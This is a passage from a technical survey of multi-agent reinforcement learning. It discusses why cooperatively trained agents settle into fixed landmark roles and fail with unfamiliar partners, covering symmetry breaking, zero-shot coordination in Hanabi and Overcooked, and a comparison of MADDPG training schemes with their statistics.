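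A partner's behaviour also includes how it chooses a landmark and what it does on the way there. Two partners might each reasonably head for the nearest landmark. In at least a third of random layouts, both would start towards the same one, leaving the trained agent with two landmarks that nobody is approaching. One partner would then have to turn round later. None of the nine combinations includes this situation, because the two fixed goals are always different. They also do not include a partner that hesitates, changes its mind or gives way.

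Partners that adapt might be easier for an inflexible agent to work with. Agent 3 nearly always fails when a scripted agent occupies landmark 3, but a partner that saw agent 3 approaching could move to another landmark. Adaptive partners could be harder for an agent that does respond to others, because both might give way at the same time and then both turn back.

However, fixed-goal agents are easy to predict, because they move directly towards their landmarks and stay there. An agent can cross the whole square in about half an episode, so the trained agent has time to see which landmarks are occupied and go to the remaining one. Failure under these conditions is strong evidence of inflexibility, but success would be weaker evidence of flexibility, because the agent might still fail with partners whose plans are less obvious.

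### The probed agents and the agents that failed

The Tartu papers do not establish that the agents knew where their partners were going and still failed with new ones, because the main probe results and the worst failures come from different agents. The probes reached 55 to 80 per cent accuracy on agents trained in random order, while the success rates of 2 to 5 per cent come from agents trained with unmodified MADDPG. Those agents had such strong preferences that their probe results were uninformative.

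The papers also do not show that representing other agents' goals causes poor generalisation. If anything, the agents with stronger evidence of such representations also did better with the scripts, at 40.4 per cent, above the one-third limit for agents that ignore their partners. But the random order changed both the habits that the agents could rely on in training and the data for the probes, so the improvement may have nothing to do with what the probes found.

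The replacement test makes it possible to probe the unmodified agents. If a researcher pooled episodes from all 18 arrangements, each partner would end up on each landmark equally often, so always guessing the same landmark would be right only a third of the time. A probe on the trained agent's hidden layer would be most informative in episodes where that agent headed for an occupied landmark. If the probe still identified the partner's landmark, the layer would contain information that the agent failed to act on. If the probe failed, the agent might never have computed the partner's goal in a usable form.

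### Partners from separate training runs

One might suspect that trained agents fail with fixed-goal partners because the scripts behave so unlike anything in training. A stricter test takes partners from another run of the same training procedure. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure for this called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. They then combined player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the total reward of each pair in a matrix. Its diagonal contains the pairs that trained together. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

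$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a small game of laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, $\bar D$ was 30.44 and $\bar O$ was 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent. The largest loss on any map was 71.7 per cent. Each agent in these experiments learned separately, without the shared critic inputs of MADDPG, so the problem is not limited to one training method.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested a game of collecting apples and one of reaching destinations, where the losses were only 0.3 and 2.2 per cent. They presume these games need no coordination. A general weakness in the trained networks should have reduced scores in these games as well as in laser tag. Laser tag is an imperfect parallel to cooperative navigation, though, because its players score at each other's expense.

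The Tartu group did not pair agents from different runs, but we can estimate the result for an extreme case in which every agent always goes to its favourite landmark and each run assigns the favourites at random. A single newcomer would then fit into an existing team a third of the time. Three agents from three different runs would all have different favourites with a probability of only 6/27, or 22 per cent.

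### Arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi has provided some of the clearest evidence on how agents play with unfamiliar partners. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints about colour or rank. They work together to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from conventions that give a hint extra meaning, and many conventions work equally well.

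Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with an established method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own training run (self-play) but only 2.52 with partners from other runs (cross-play). In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Like a landmark preference, this convention depends on a label that could be swapped for any other without changing the game.

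Cross-play scores can still overestimate how well an agent will play with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with a strong self-play agent. The agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but averaged 9.15 with people. In 85 per cent of those games, the team made so many mistakes that the game ended early. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, so their lack of skill does not explain the low score.

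*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) extends cross-play to three players, the same number as in cooperative navigation. Agents trained to avoid arbitrary conventions scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 when all three came from different training runs. Coordination was harder for teams of three different agents than for teams with two copies of one agent and one of another, as expected from the counting argument for landmarks.

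### Human partners in Overcooked

Unlike scripts and separately trained agents, people can learn a partner's habits during the game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a network that imitated recorded human play. The researchers tested both kinds first with another imitation network, built from separate recordings, and then with 60 people.

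The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the imitation network used for testing. Human players are slower and less consistent than a trained agent, which could explain part of the drop. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with that same network. Its score, an estimate of what a well-matched partner could achieve, was far higher than the self-play agents'. With real people, the agents trained on imitated human play again earned significantly more than the self-play agents ($p = 0.01$), but the advantage was smaller.

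Carroll and colleagues speculate about why, based on individual games they observed. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in it, and players learned to stay clear. If Carroll and colleagues are right, an adaptable partner can partly make up for an inflexible agent, which the Tartu scripts could not do.

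### Current tests with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play between agents trained from different random seeds has become the standard test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with an unseen partner at the first meeting. Critics have worried that agents trained with the same code are too alike. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this by varying details of the code, such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. In Yokai, a benchmark that its creators proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The experiment covers only one game and the training method of Hu and colleagues, and it excludes implementations that performed poorly in self-play. It also does not show that agents trained from different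 seeds are an adequate substitute for human partners.

Wolski and colleagues also warn that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, so an average from a few seeds can mislead. The fixed-goal results have the same problem, since scores are high on favourites and near zero elsewhere.

Studies with people now often pair each participant with more kinds of agent. Carroll and colleagues gave each participant only one kind, while participants in *CooT* (2025) play Overcooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. Researchers can then compare agents with the same person, but that person also gets practice. The team's score may not be enough to judge a partner. In Hanabi, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that the final score only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent.

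*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed that an agent observe ten games between its future team-mates before joining them, to test how well it recognises their conventions. The Tartu agents could not have used such a preview because they have no memory.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces costly tests with people. It uses networks trained on more than 100,000 recorded human games of Hanabi as stand-ins. Each candidate agent plays 1,000 games with these stand-ins, which run on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. Unlike a fixed-goal agent, a stand-in chooses each move based on the whole history of the game, including any unexpected moves by its partner. Dizdarević and colleagues still describe play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as an unsolved problem.

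## Why agents trained together settle into different roles

In all five Tartu training runs, the agents came to prefer different landmarks. This is an example of symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable agents settle into different fixed roles even though any other assignment of those roles would work just as well.

Settling into different roles makes the agents more likely to succeed. Suppose three agents must cover three landmarks, and each agent chooses one. Of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 put one agent at every landmark. Agents that choose independently and at random therefore succeed in 6 of 27 cases, or 22 per cent. If they stick to any one of those six assignments, they succeed every time.

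A bias that all the agents share lowers their chance of success. If every agent chooses landmark $k$ with probability $p_k$, they succeed with probability $6p_1p_2p_3$, which is largest when all three probabilities are one third. Larger teams succeed even less often. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a permutation game in which $n$ agents each pick one of $n$ actions and earn a reward only if all the picks differ. With four agents, 24 of the 256 combinations, or 9 per cent, earn the reward.

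### Two agents at a saddle point

With two agents and two options, A and B, the game is small enough to follow training by hand. The team earns 1 if the agents choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 choose A. The expected reward is

$$J = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q - 2pq,$$

and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p.$$

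Agent 1 should choose A more often whenever agent 2 chooses it less than half the time, and the reverse. At $p = q = 1/2$ both gradients are zero. To see what kind of point this is, write $p = 1/2 + u$ and $q = 1/2 + v$, which gives

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2uv.$$

The reward falls if both agents shift towards the same option and rises if they shift towards different ones. A point that is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another is called a saddle.

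Suppose training starts close to it, at $p = 0.51$ and $q = 0.49$, and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient.

| Step | $p$ | $q$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.483 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| 20 | 0.883 | 0.117 | 0.794 |
| 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each step multiplies the difference $p - q$ by 1.2, so the difference stays small for a long time and then grows quickly, separating the roles. (At step 22 the formula would put $p$ above 1, but a probability cannot exceed 1.) Swapping the two starting values swaps the final roles.

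The agents can also move apart when both start on the same side of one half, because each step multiplies $p + q - 1$, the tendency they have in common, by 0.8. From $p = 0.60$ and $q = 0.59$, ten steps lead to 0.541 and 0.479, and the agents then move apart as before. A starting difference ten times smaller delays the outcome by only about 13 steps. Training stays at the saddle only if the agents are exactly alike, and separately trained networks start from different random weights.

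Fu and colleagues prove that agents with separate policies can learn an optimal solution to this game by stochastic policy gradient, which follows noisy estimates of these gradients. Their proof relies on a general result that such noise moves training away from saddle points. When they trained four agents with separate policies on the permutation game, each run settled on one of the 24 successful assignments.

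MADDPG's actors output pushes instead of probabilities, so the two-agent game is only a model of what happens in navigation. But the feedback is the same, because the critic's estimate for one agent's action depends on what the others do. A slight habit in one agent therefore changes which action is best for its partners. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also traces different roles to small but persistent differences between agents. When the experimenters removed the labels that distinguished the agents, the policies became fully symmetric, and small disturbances pushed all the agents in the same direction.

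### The limit on a shared policy

Researchers often train one network and give every agent a copy, which saves parameters and data. If the copies also receive the same input, then $p = q$ and

$$J = 2p(1-p).$$

With a shared policy, the best value is 1/2, at $p = 1/2$. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that a shared policy cannot learn an optimal solution. The reward can exceed 1/2 only if $p$ and $q$ differ, which a shared policy doesn't allow. Giving the critic information about all the agents doesn't help, because the limit comes from what the policy can represent.

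Neither agent can improve on this result by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. When $q = 1/2$, for example, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever agent 1 chooses for $p$. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when agents share a reward, a policy that is locally the best among those that treat interchangeable agents alike is always a Nash equilibrium. They also identify broad classes of games in which a randomised optimum of this kind is unstable when several agents change in different ways at once, as at the saddle.

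Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, ran seven existing training methods on these games. When agents sampled their actions from the trained policy, six methods succeeded half the time with two agents and 22 per cent of the time with three, as the formulas predict. When every agent took its most probable action, those six never succeeded. The seventh always succeeded when trained and tested on the same game. Its agents choose in a fixed order and each receives the earlier choices as input, so their inputs differ. Copies of a MADDPG actor would fail like the other six, since they act simultaneously and the actor always returns the same push for a given input.

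One remedy is to add each agent's number to its input. Fu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge and have to trade places, so one must wait. A shared network scored −0.64. With agent numbers, it reached the optimum of −0.48, as did separate networks. Agent numbers can help even where the agents' positions differ. In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, a shared network won 35.3 per cent of games without agent numbers and 89.1 per cent with them.

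Random numbers are an alternative. Patil and colleagues consider $n$ identical agents that each draw $k$ random bits, broadcast them, and take roles in the order of the resulting numbers. All the numbers differ with probability

$$\frac{2^k(2^k-1)\cdots(2^k-n+1)}{2^{nk}}.$$

For three agents this is 37.5 per cent with two bits and 98.8 per cent with eight. Patil and colleagues present the formula as the best that identical agents can do, but their proof assumes that agents with equal numbers always fail, when they could still choose differently by luck. With one bit, the formula puts three agents' chance of success at zero, although choosing at random would succeed 22 per cent of the time.

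### Indices and positions in navigation

In cooperative navigation, the three agents can divide the landmarks by index, because "landmark 2" means the same thing to all of them. Their networks have separate weights, so each agent can learn to go to a different index. This rule is also easy to represent, since a weighted sum is enough to push an agent towards a given landmark.

A shared network cannot assign landmark 1 to agent 1 and landmark 2 to agent 2, because its input doesn't identify which agent it is controlling. But its copies receive different inputs, since each agent has its own position, so the limit of one half doesn't apply. The random starting positions serve the same purpose as the broadcast random numbers, because every agent sees them and they practically never coincide. Patil and colleagues found this effect in a foraging task where food reappears at random places. Agents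 scored about as well without the random numbers as with them.

Positions could even settle the whole assignment without any labels. Suppose every agent considers the six possible assignments, adds up the three distances that each would require, and goes where the shortest assignment sends it. With agents at $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and landmarks at $L_1, L_2, L_3$, this is the permutation $\sigma$ that minimises

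$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert x_j - L_{\sigma(j)} \rVert.$$

All the agents choose the same assignment because they all see the same positions. They also keep to it without memory. If they move straight towards their landmarks, the total distance for that assignment falls by the full distance they travel, and the total for any other assignment can't fall by more.

The rule also works with partners that ignore it, once they have reached their landmarks. Suppose two fixed-goal agents stand on landmarks 2 and 3. The remaining agent could go straight to landmark 1, or it could go to landmark 2 while the agent there moves on to landmark 1. The second option adds up to a detour through landmark 2, which is never shorter than the direct route, so under the rule the remaining agent goes to landmark 1, the free one.

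The Tartu papers do not test whether a network with two layers of 128 units can learn this rule, and there are two reasons to expect difficulty. The rule depends on distances, which cannot be calculated as a weighted sum of coordinates. Also, two agents that start almost side by side may have to go in opposite directions, but a shared network receives nearly the same numbers for both and will tend to send them the same way.

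### Fixed and responsive roles

When a random landmark is left free, an agent with a fixed role succeeds in one of three cases, whereas one that responds to its partners could succeed in all three. Training with the same partners gives an agent little reason to learn to respond. Suppose that a partner takes the agent's usual landmark in a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes, and that the agent then finds the free one with probability $x$. If all goes well in the other episodes, the success rate is

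$$S = 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon x, \qquad \frac{dS}{dx} = \varepsilon.$$

When the landmark is taken in 1 per cent of episodes, a perfect response raises success by at most one percentage point. When a random landmark is free, $\varepsilon$ is 2/3 and the same response raises success by up to 67 points. As the partners settle into their roles during training, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and so does the pressure to respond.

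The scores with fixed-goal partners fit this account. Agents 1 and 2, which had sometimes swapped landmarks, did better on each other's landmark than agent 3 did on either. But this is a small sample from a single run, and other differences between the agents could produce the same pattern.

The reward counts distances at every step, so a team that chose the shortest assignment in each episode would earn more than one with fixed roles. But the agents can earn this extra reward only by changing together. Once agents 2 and 3 always go to landmarks 2 and 3, agent 1 does best to go to landmark 1, even when another landmark is much closer. Fixed roles are therefore another Nash equilibrium, and one that agents reach early in training by following a simple rule. In the preprint of *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, Matiisen and colleagues suggest that preventing "simple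 symmetry-breaking solutions" would encourage agents to read one another's intentions. The argument above supports this only to the extent that preventing fixed roles would remove a reason for agents to ignore those intentions.

### What a convention is worth to outsiders

Symmetry breaking works well for a team that will always stay together. It raises three agents' chance of success from 22 to 100 per cent, at least in the bare game, and requires no messages or model of the partners. Fu and colleagues therefore advise designers to always include agent-specific information in a policy's input.

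Even such a team can run into trouble if the right assignment changes. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyse $N$ agents that choose among $N$ lanes, each with room for one. Agents that cannot tell themselves apart choose at random, and each collides with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1},$$

which is 50 per cent for two agents and approaches 63 per cent for large teams. Lee and colleagues grant that agent numbers solve this problem as long as the best assignment stays the same. If it depends on something that no agent can observe, fixed roles become outdated, and they propose a central coordinator that reassigns the agents during operation. Their evidence comes from toy games. Navigation is also more forgiving, because every agent can see which landmarks its partners occupy and could reassign itself.

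A convention can lose all its value when agents from different training runs are paired. In the two-agent game, half of all training runs end with agent 1 on A and half with agent 1 on B. If agent 1 comes from one run and agent 2 from another, they succeed half the time, as often as if they had chosen by tossing coins. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. The side is settled at random in each training run, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Arbitrary conventions work when everyone involved knows them, as drivers know which side of the road their country uses.

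The robots could also slow down, which is safer with strangers but less efficient. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with such a choice. Two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
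| Agent picks 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained together can earn 2 by settling on either action 1 or action 2. In a large population where half the teams chose each action, agents paired with strangers from other teams earn 0 on average. Agents that always pick action 3 earn 1 with any partner.

Actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable here because swapping their names changes no rewards. Forkel and colleagues call a policy symmetry-equivariant if no such renaming changes it, and symmetry-breaking otherwise. They prove that training can force policies to be equivariant by adding a large enough bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agents' choices are. Above some threshold, every training run leads to the same policy, whatever its initial weights. The proof covers policies that store separate action probabilities for every possible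 history, which a neural network does not do.

We can calculate the threshold for the two-agent game. Near one half, the entropy of an agent's choice is about $\ln 2 - 2u^2$. If the agents move apart by equal amounts, so that $u = w$ and $v = -w$, the reward plus $\alpha$ times their total entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\alpha \ln 2 + 2(1 - 2\alpha)\,w^2.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, moving apart no longer helps, and the saddle becomes a maximum. All runs now reach the same policy, but under it each agent chooses by coin toss, so the team succeeds half the time. This game has no equivalent of action 3. Forkel and colleagues likewise warn that the policy this training produces can be far from the best equivariant one.

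### Coordination without shared labels

Treutlein and colleagues turn the problem of outsiders into a formal game. Several designers, one for each place in the team, receive the same task, but each designer's copy has randomly renamed agents, states, actions and observations. Each designer trains a whole team with a learning algorithm and keeps one member. The kept agents then play together, with all names translated back. If every designer uses the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, its value is

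$$U(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[J\left(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2, \dots, \pi^{(N)}_N\right)\right],$$

where $\pi^{(i)}_i$ is the agent that designer $i$ keeps. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest value.

This game makes landmark preferences useless in the navigation task. If every designer receives the landmarks in a different random order, an agent trained to go to "landmark 2" goes to a random landmark in the original task. Three such agents succeed 22 per cent of the time, the same rate as without training. The shortest-total-distance rule doesn't use labels, so reordering the landmarks doesn't affect it.

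However, Treutlein and colleagues show that ignoring labels may not be enough. In one example, two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 when they choose the same lever and −1 when they don't. With no shared labels, they can only guess in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds, and both are optimal for Other-Play, the training method of Hu and colleagues that discourages arbitrary conventions. But if one agent repeats and its partner switches, their average total is −0.5, because they always choose different levers in the second round after matching in the first.

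Treutlein and colleagues prove that designers can solve the label-free problem by agreeing beforehand on a rule for choosing between such plans. But this rule can be arbitrary, and the problem was meant to exclude arbitrary rules. They conclude that the formal problem does not serve its purpose, and propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

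Navigation has a similar ambiguity. Agents could minimise the total distance travelled or the longest single journey, and neither rule depends on the agents' labels. Suppose agent 1 is at (0, 0), agent 2 is on a landmark at (0.9, 0.3), a second landmark at (1.8, 0) is unoccupied, and the third agent is already on the third landmark, far away. Under the first rule, agent 2 stays where it is and agent 1 travels 1.8 units to the unoccupied landmark. Under the second, agent 1 moves to agent 2's landmark and agent 2 moves to the unoccupied one, each travelling about 0.95 units. If agent 1 follows the first rule and agent 2 follows the second, both head for the unoccupied landmark. The reward normally favours one assignment in any given layout, so perfectly trained agents would agree, but a team that covers all three landmarks in only half of its episodes is far from perfectly trained.

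## Three changes to MADDPG compared

In ordinary MADDPG, each agent always trains with the same two partners, listed in the same order, so the agents can easily settle into fixed roles. Matiisen and colleagues tried three changes meant to make agents less dependent on their partners' habits. They tested the agents from each scheme with the partners they had trained with and with fixed-goal agents.

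### Shuffling the order of the agents

The first scheme randomly orders the three agents at the start of each episode. This order determines where each partner's position appears in an agent's observation.

Without shuffling, agent 1 always finds agent 3 in places 13 and 14. If agent 3 nearly always goes to landmark 3, agent 1 can learn that the agent in those places is heading for landmark 3. With shuffling, those places belong to agent 2 in half of the episodes. If agent 2 usually goes to landmark 2, the old assumption is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between landmarks 2 and 3. Agent 1 has no memory to help it work out which partner is which, so it has to judge each one by its position.

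In the preprint of *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, the Tartu group argue that choosing among three policies at random does not depart from on-policy learning, in which a policy learns only from its own behaviour, because the three are sub-policies of one random "super-policy". The distinction matters little for MADDPG anyway, because the method learns from a replay buffer of records that older versions of the networks produced.

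Networks without memory could also change places at every time step. Matiisen and colleagues tried this and saw little difference, so they kept one shuffle per episode, which also works for networks with memory.

However, shuffling still allows fixed roles, because the landmarks keep their places on the list and each network keeps its own weights. If one network always goes to landmark 1, another to landmark 2 and the third to landmark 3, they succeed in any order. So it is not obvious why shuffling weakens landmark preferences.

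The super-policy argument suggests a possible reason. The worry about on-policy learning makes most sense if each network also learns from episodes in which another network was acting in its place. Each network would then adapt to an average of all the networks, including itself. In the game where two agents must choose different options, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of choosing option A, the gradient for $p$ would change from $1 - 2q$ to

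$$1 - 2\cdot\frac{p+q}{2} = 1 - p - q.$$

The gradient for $q$ would be the same, so a small initial difference between the agents would no longer grow into separate roles. This is a guess, since neither Tartu paper describes how the replay buffers work under shuffling.

### One shared network

In the second scheme, one network controls all three agents, so its copies cannot learn to prefer different landmarks.

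This eliminates only differences in preference between the copies, although Matiisen and colleagues describe it as eliminating the option of landmark preferences. All three copies could still favour landmark 1, which would be worse for the team than having no preference. Giving each copy an agent number would let them behave differently again, as *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves for agents in general, but it would also allow fixed roles to return.

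### An ensemble for each position

The third scheme comes from Lowe and colleagues, who were mainly concerned that agents in competitive games overfit to their opponents. Each agent $i$ has $K$ networks, or sub-policies, and one of them acts in each episode, chosen at random. Training maximises the average reward over the choice,

$$J_e(\mu_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[R_i \mid \mu_i^{(k)}\right],$$

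where $R_i$ is the agent's total reward and $\mu_i^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th sub-policy. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer and starts from different random weights. With $K = 3$, the value that Lowe and colleagues chose for cooperative navigation, each sub-policy can meet 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of partners.

These nine pairs may still be very similar. Each of agent 1's sub-policies has to work with every sub-policy that might control agents 2 and 3. The simplest way to make all the combinations work is for all of agent 1's sub-policies to go to one landmark, all of agent 2's to another, and all of agent 3's to the third. Training an ensemble therefore favors a fixed role for each agent and doesn't reward differences among that agent's sub-policies.

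Lowe and colleagues also made cooperating agents use "the same policies at each episode" to speed up convergence. If this means all the agents used the sub-policy with the same number, the ensemble was three separate teams, and each network still had only two partners. The Tartu papers do not specify whether their agents chose sub-policies independently.

### Success rates over five runs

The table gives average success rates and standard deviations, calculated from five values for co-trained partners (one per training run) and 45 for fixed-goal partners (nine per run).

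| Training scheme | Co-trained partners | Fixed-goal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.2% ± 9.8 | 31.0% ± 29.9 |
| Shared network | 32.8% ± 7.7 | 38.0% ± 5.3 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% ± 7.6 | 40.4% ± 5.5 |
| Ensemble | 60.8% ± 4.8 | 29.5% ± 32.4 |

The ensemble agents behaved much like unmodified ones. They had the highest average with their own partners but did poorly with fixed-goal agents. Their large standard deviation with fixed-goal agents reflects the favourite landmarks that Matiisen and colleagues observed. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly reports that methods of diversifying partners that should work in competitive games have failed in cooperative ones.

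Agents with a shared network did better with scripted fixed-goal agents than with copies of themselves, which surprised Matiisen and colleagues. They explain that fixed-goal agents always do their part, whereas copies often fail because they have similar preferences. Two copies that start close together probably head for the same landmark. A shared preference for a particular landmark index is less likely, since success rates with fixed-goal agents would then vary more between free landmarks.

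The two tests also have different success rates by chance. Three agents choosing landmarks at random cover all of them 22 per cent of the time, while a single agent choosing at random finds the one free landmark 33 per cent of the time. The shared network was 11 points above chance when playing with its copies, but only 5 points above chance in the single-agent test. By this comparison, it coordinated better with its copies, even though its success rate with them was lower.

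Shuffling reduced the shortfall with fixed-goal partners but did not eliminate it. The shuffled agents succeeded 43.0 per cent of the time as a team and 40.4 per cent with fixed-goal partners. These similar rates understate the effect of changing partners, because fixed-goal partners never fail and an adaptable agent should do much better with them. If each agent does its part independently, as in the earlier estimate for unmodified agents, a team success rate of 43 per cent implies about 75 per cent per agent. With fixed-goal partners, the shuffled agents fell 35 points short of their estimated rate, while unmodified agents fell 51 points short of theirs over all five runs.

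### Distances and collisions

With co-trained partners, the schemes differed much less in their distances from the landmarks than in their success rates.

| Training scheme | Distance, co-trained | Collisions, co-trained | Distance, fixed-goal | Collisions, fixed-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.221 | 0.500 | 0.299 | 6.289 |
| Shared network | 0.220 | 0.304 | 0.280 | 4.772 |
| Shuffled order | 0.215 | 0.488 | 0.283 | 4.933 |
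| Ensemble | 0.212 | 0.532 | 0.303 | 6.829 |

The copies of a shared network were as close to the landmarks on average as unmodified agents, and they collided less. They therefore did at least as well on the two things the reward measures, even though they covered all three landmarks far less often. This may be because the distance is averaged over every time step. Agents with fixed roles sometimes have to pass a nearby landmark to reach their own, while agents without fixed roles can go to a nearby one and gain reward sooner, at the risk of ending up on the same landmark. The reward includes no bonus for covering all three, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean that training failed.

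Matiisen and colleagues report that the shared scheme was unstable, sometimes generalising surprisingly well and sometimes failing to learn good policies. The standard deviations show little of this instability. With co-trained partners, the shared runs varied less than the unmodified ones.

### How strong the evidence is

Matiisen and colleagues compared the schemes in pairs with a two-sided permutation test. The test pools the values from two schemes, divides them into two groups in other ways, and counts how often the averages differ by at least as much as they did in the experiment. It gave these p-values:

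| Comparison | Co-trained partners | Fixed-goal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified and shared | 0.016 | 0.131 |
| Unmodified and shuffled | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| Unmodified and ensemble | 0.333 | 0.817 |
| Shared and shuffled | 0.087 | 0.036 |
| Shared and ensemble | 0.008 | 0.089 |
| Shuffled and ensemble | 0.008 | 0.030 |

There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With co-trained partners, the ensemble reached this value against both the shared and the shuffled scheme, so every ensemble run must have beaten every run of those two schemes. The ensemble's advantage over unmodified training could easily be chance. Shuffling's 12-point drop with co-trained partners could also be chance, although the evidence for it is stronger.

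With fixed-goal partners, shuffling gained 9 points over unmodified training (p = 0.044). This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but there were six comparisons for each kind of partner. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold by six, to 0.0083, and no result with fixed-goal partners meets it.

The test also treats the 45 values as independent, although they come from only five training runs and the nine values from each run depend on the same three networks. If some runs go better than others, the test will overstate the evidence. This is a particular concern for the comparison between shared and shuffled agents, where a difference of only 2.4 points has a p-value of 0.036.

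For unmodified agents, the dependence may have the opposite effect. Matiisen and colleagues list nine success rates from one run, and these rates have a standard deviation of about 31 points, as large as the figure for all five runs. Nearly all of the variation therefore seems to be within runs, where agents with a high success rate on their favourite landmark have low rates on the others. These differences largely cancel in a run's average, so the averages could be quite stable from run to run. Testing five run averages per scheme would avoid both problems, but neither Tartu paper reports these averages.

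There is better evidence that shuffling removed strong landmark preferences. The standard deviation with fixed-goal partners fell from 29.9 to 5.5 points. If even one of the five shuffled runs had varied as much as the unmodified run just described, the standard deviation over all 45 values would have been at least 14.

But shuffling did more to even out the agents' success across landmarks than to help them find the free one. In the run described, unmodified agents succeeded 65 to 78 per cent of the time on their favourite landmarks and averaged 14 per cent on the others. Compared with that run, shuffling lowered success on favourites by about 33 points and raised it on the others by about 26. An agent can succeed about equally often whichever landmark is free without paying attention to its partners, for example by always going to the landmark nearest its starting point. The shuffled agents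 were only 7 points above the one-third limit for agents that ignore their partners.

Shuffling helps an agent that may have to fill in for any missing teammate, though the agent will still fail in most episodes. If the 12-point drop is real, shuffling hurts a team that stays together.

### Later uses of shuffling

Later researchers have reordered agents to make training more efficient. In the cooperative navigation tests described here, they measured how well agents did with their own training partners, so these tests do not replicate the Tartu result on unfamiliar partners.

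*Experience Augmentation* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) creates extra training records for MADDPG by shuffling the agents within records from the replay buffer. It applies the same permutation to the agents' observations, actions, rewards and next observations. The new record is as valid as the original because the agents are interchangeable. After each ordinary update, the networks train on several of these extra records, so each agent's network also learns from the other agents' experience.

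With three agents and at least ten random seeds, the average distance to the landmarks was 0.245 with unmodified training. It fell to 0.226 with three extra updates and 0.205 with 15, but 31 extra updates gave a worse result than unmodified training, at 0.273. In another task, where simulated drones provide network coverage, Ye and colleagues compared this method with extra updates on unshuffled records. The unshuffled updates gave a worse final result than ordinary MADDPG, so the method's benefit did not come simply from training more often.

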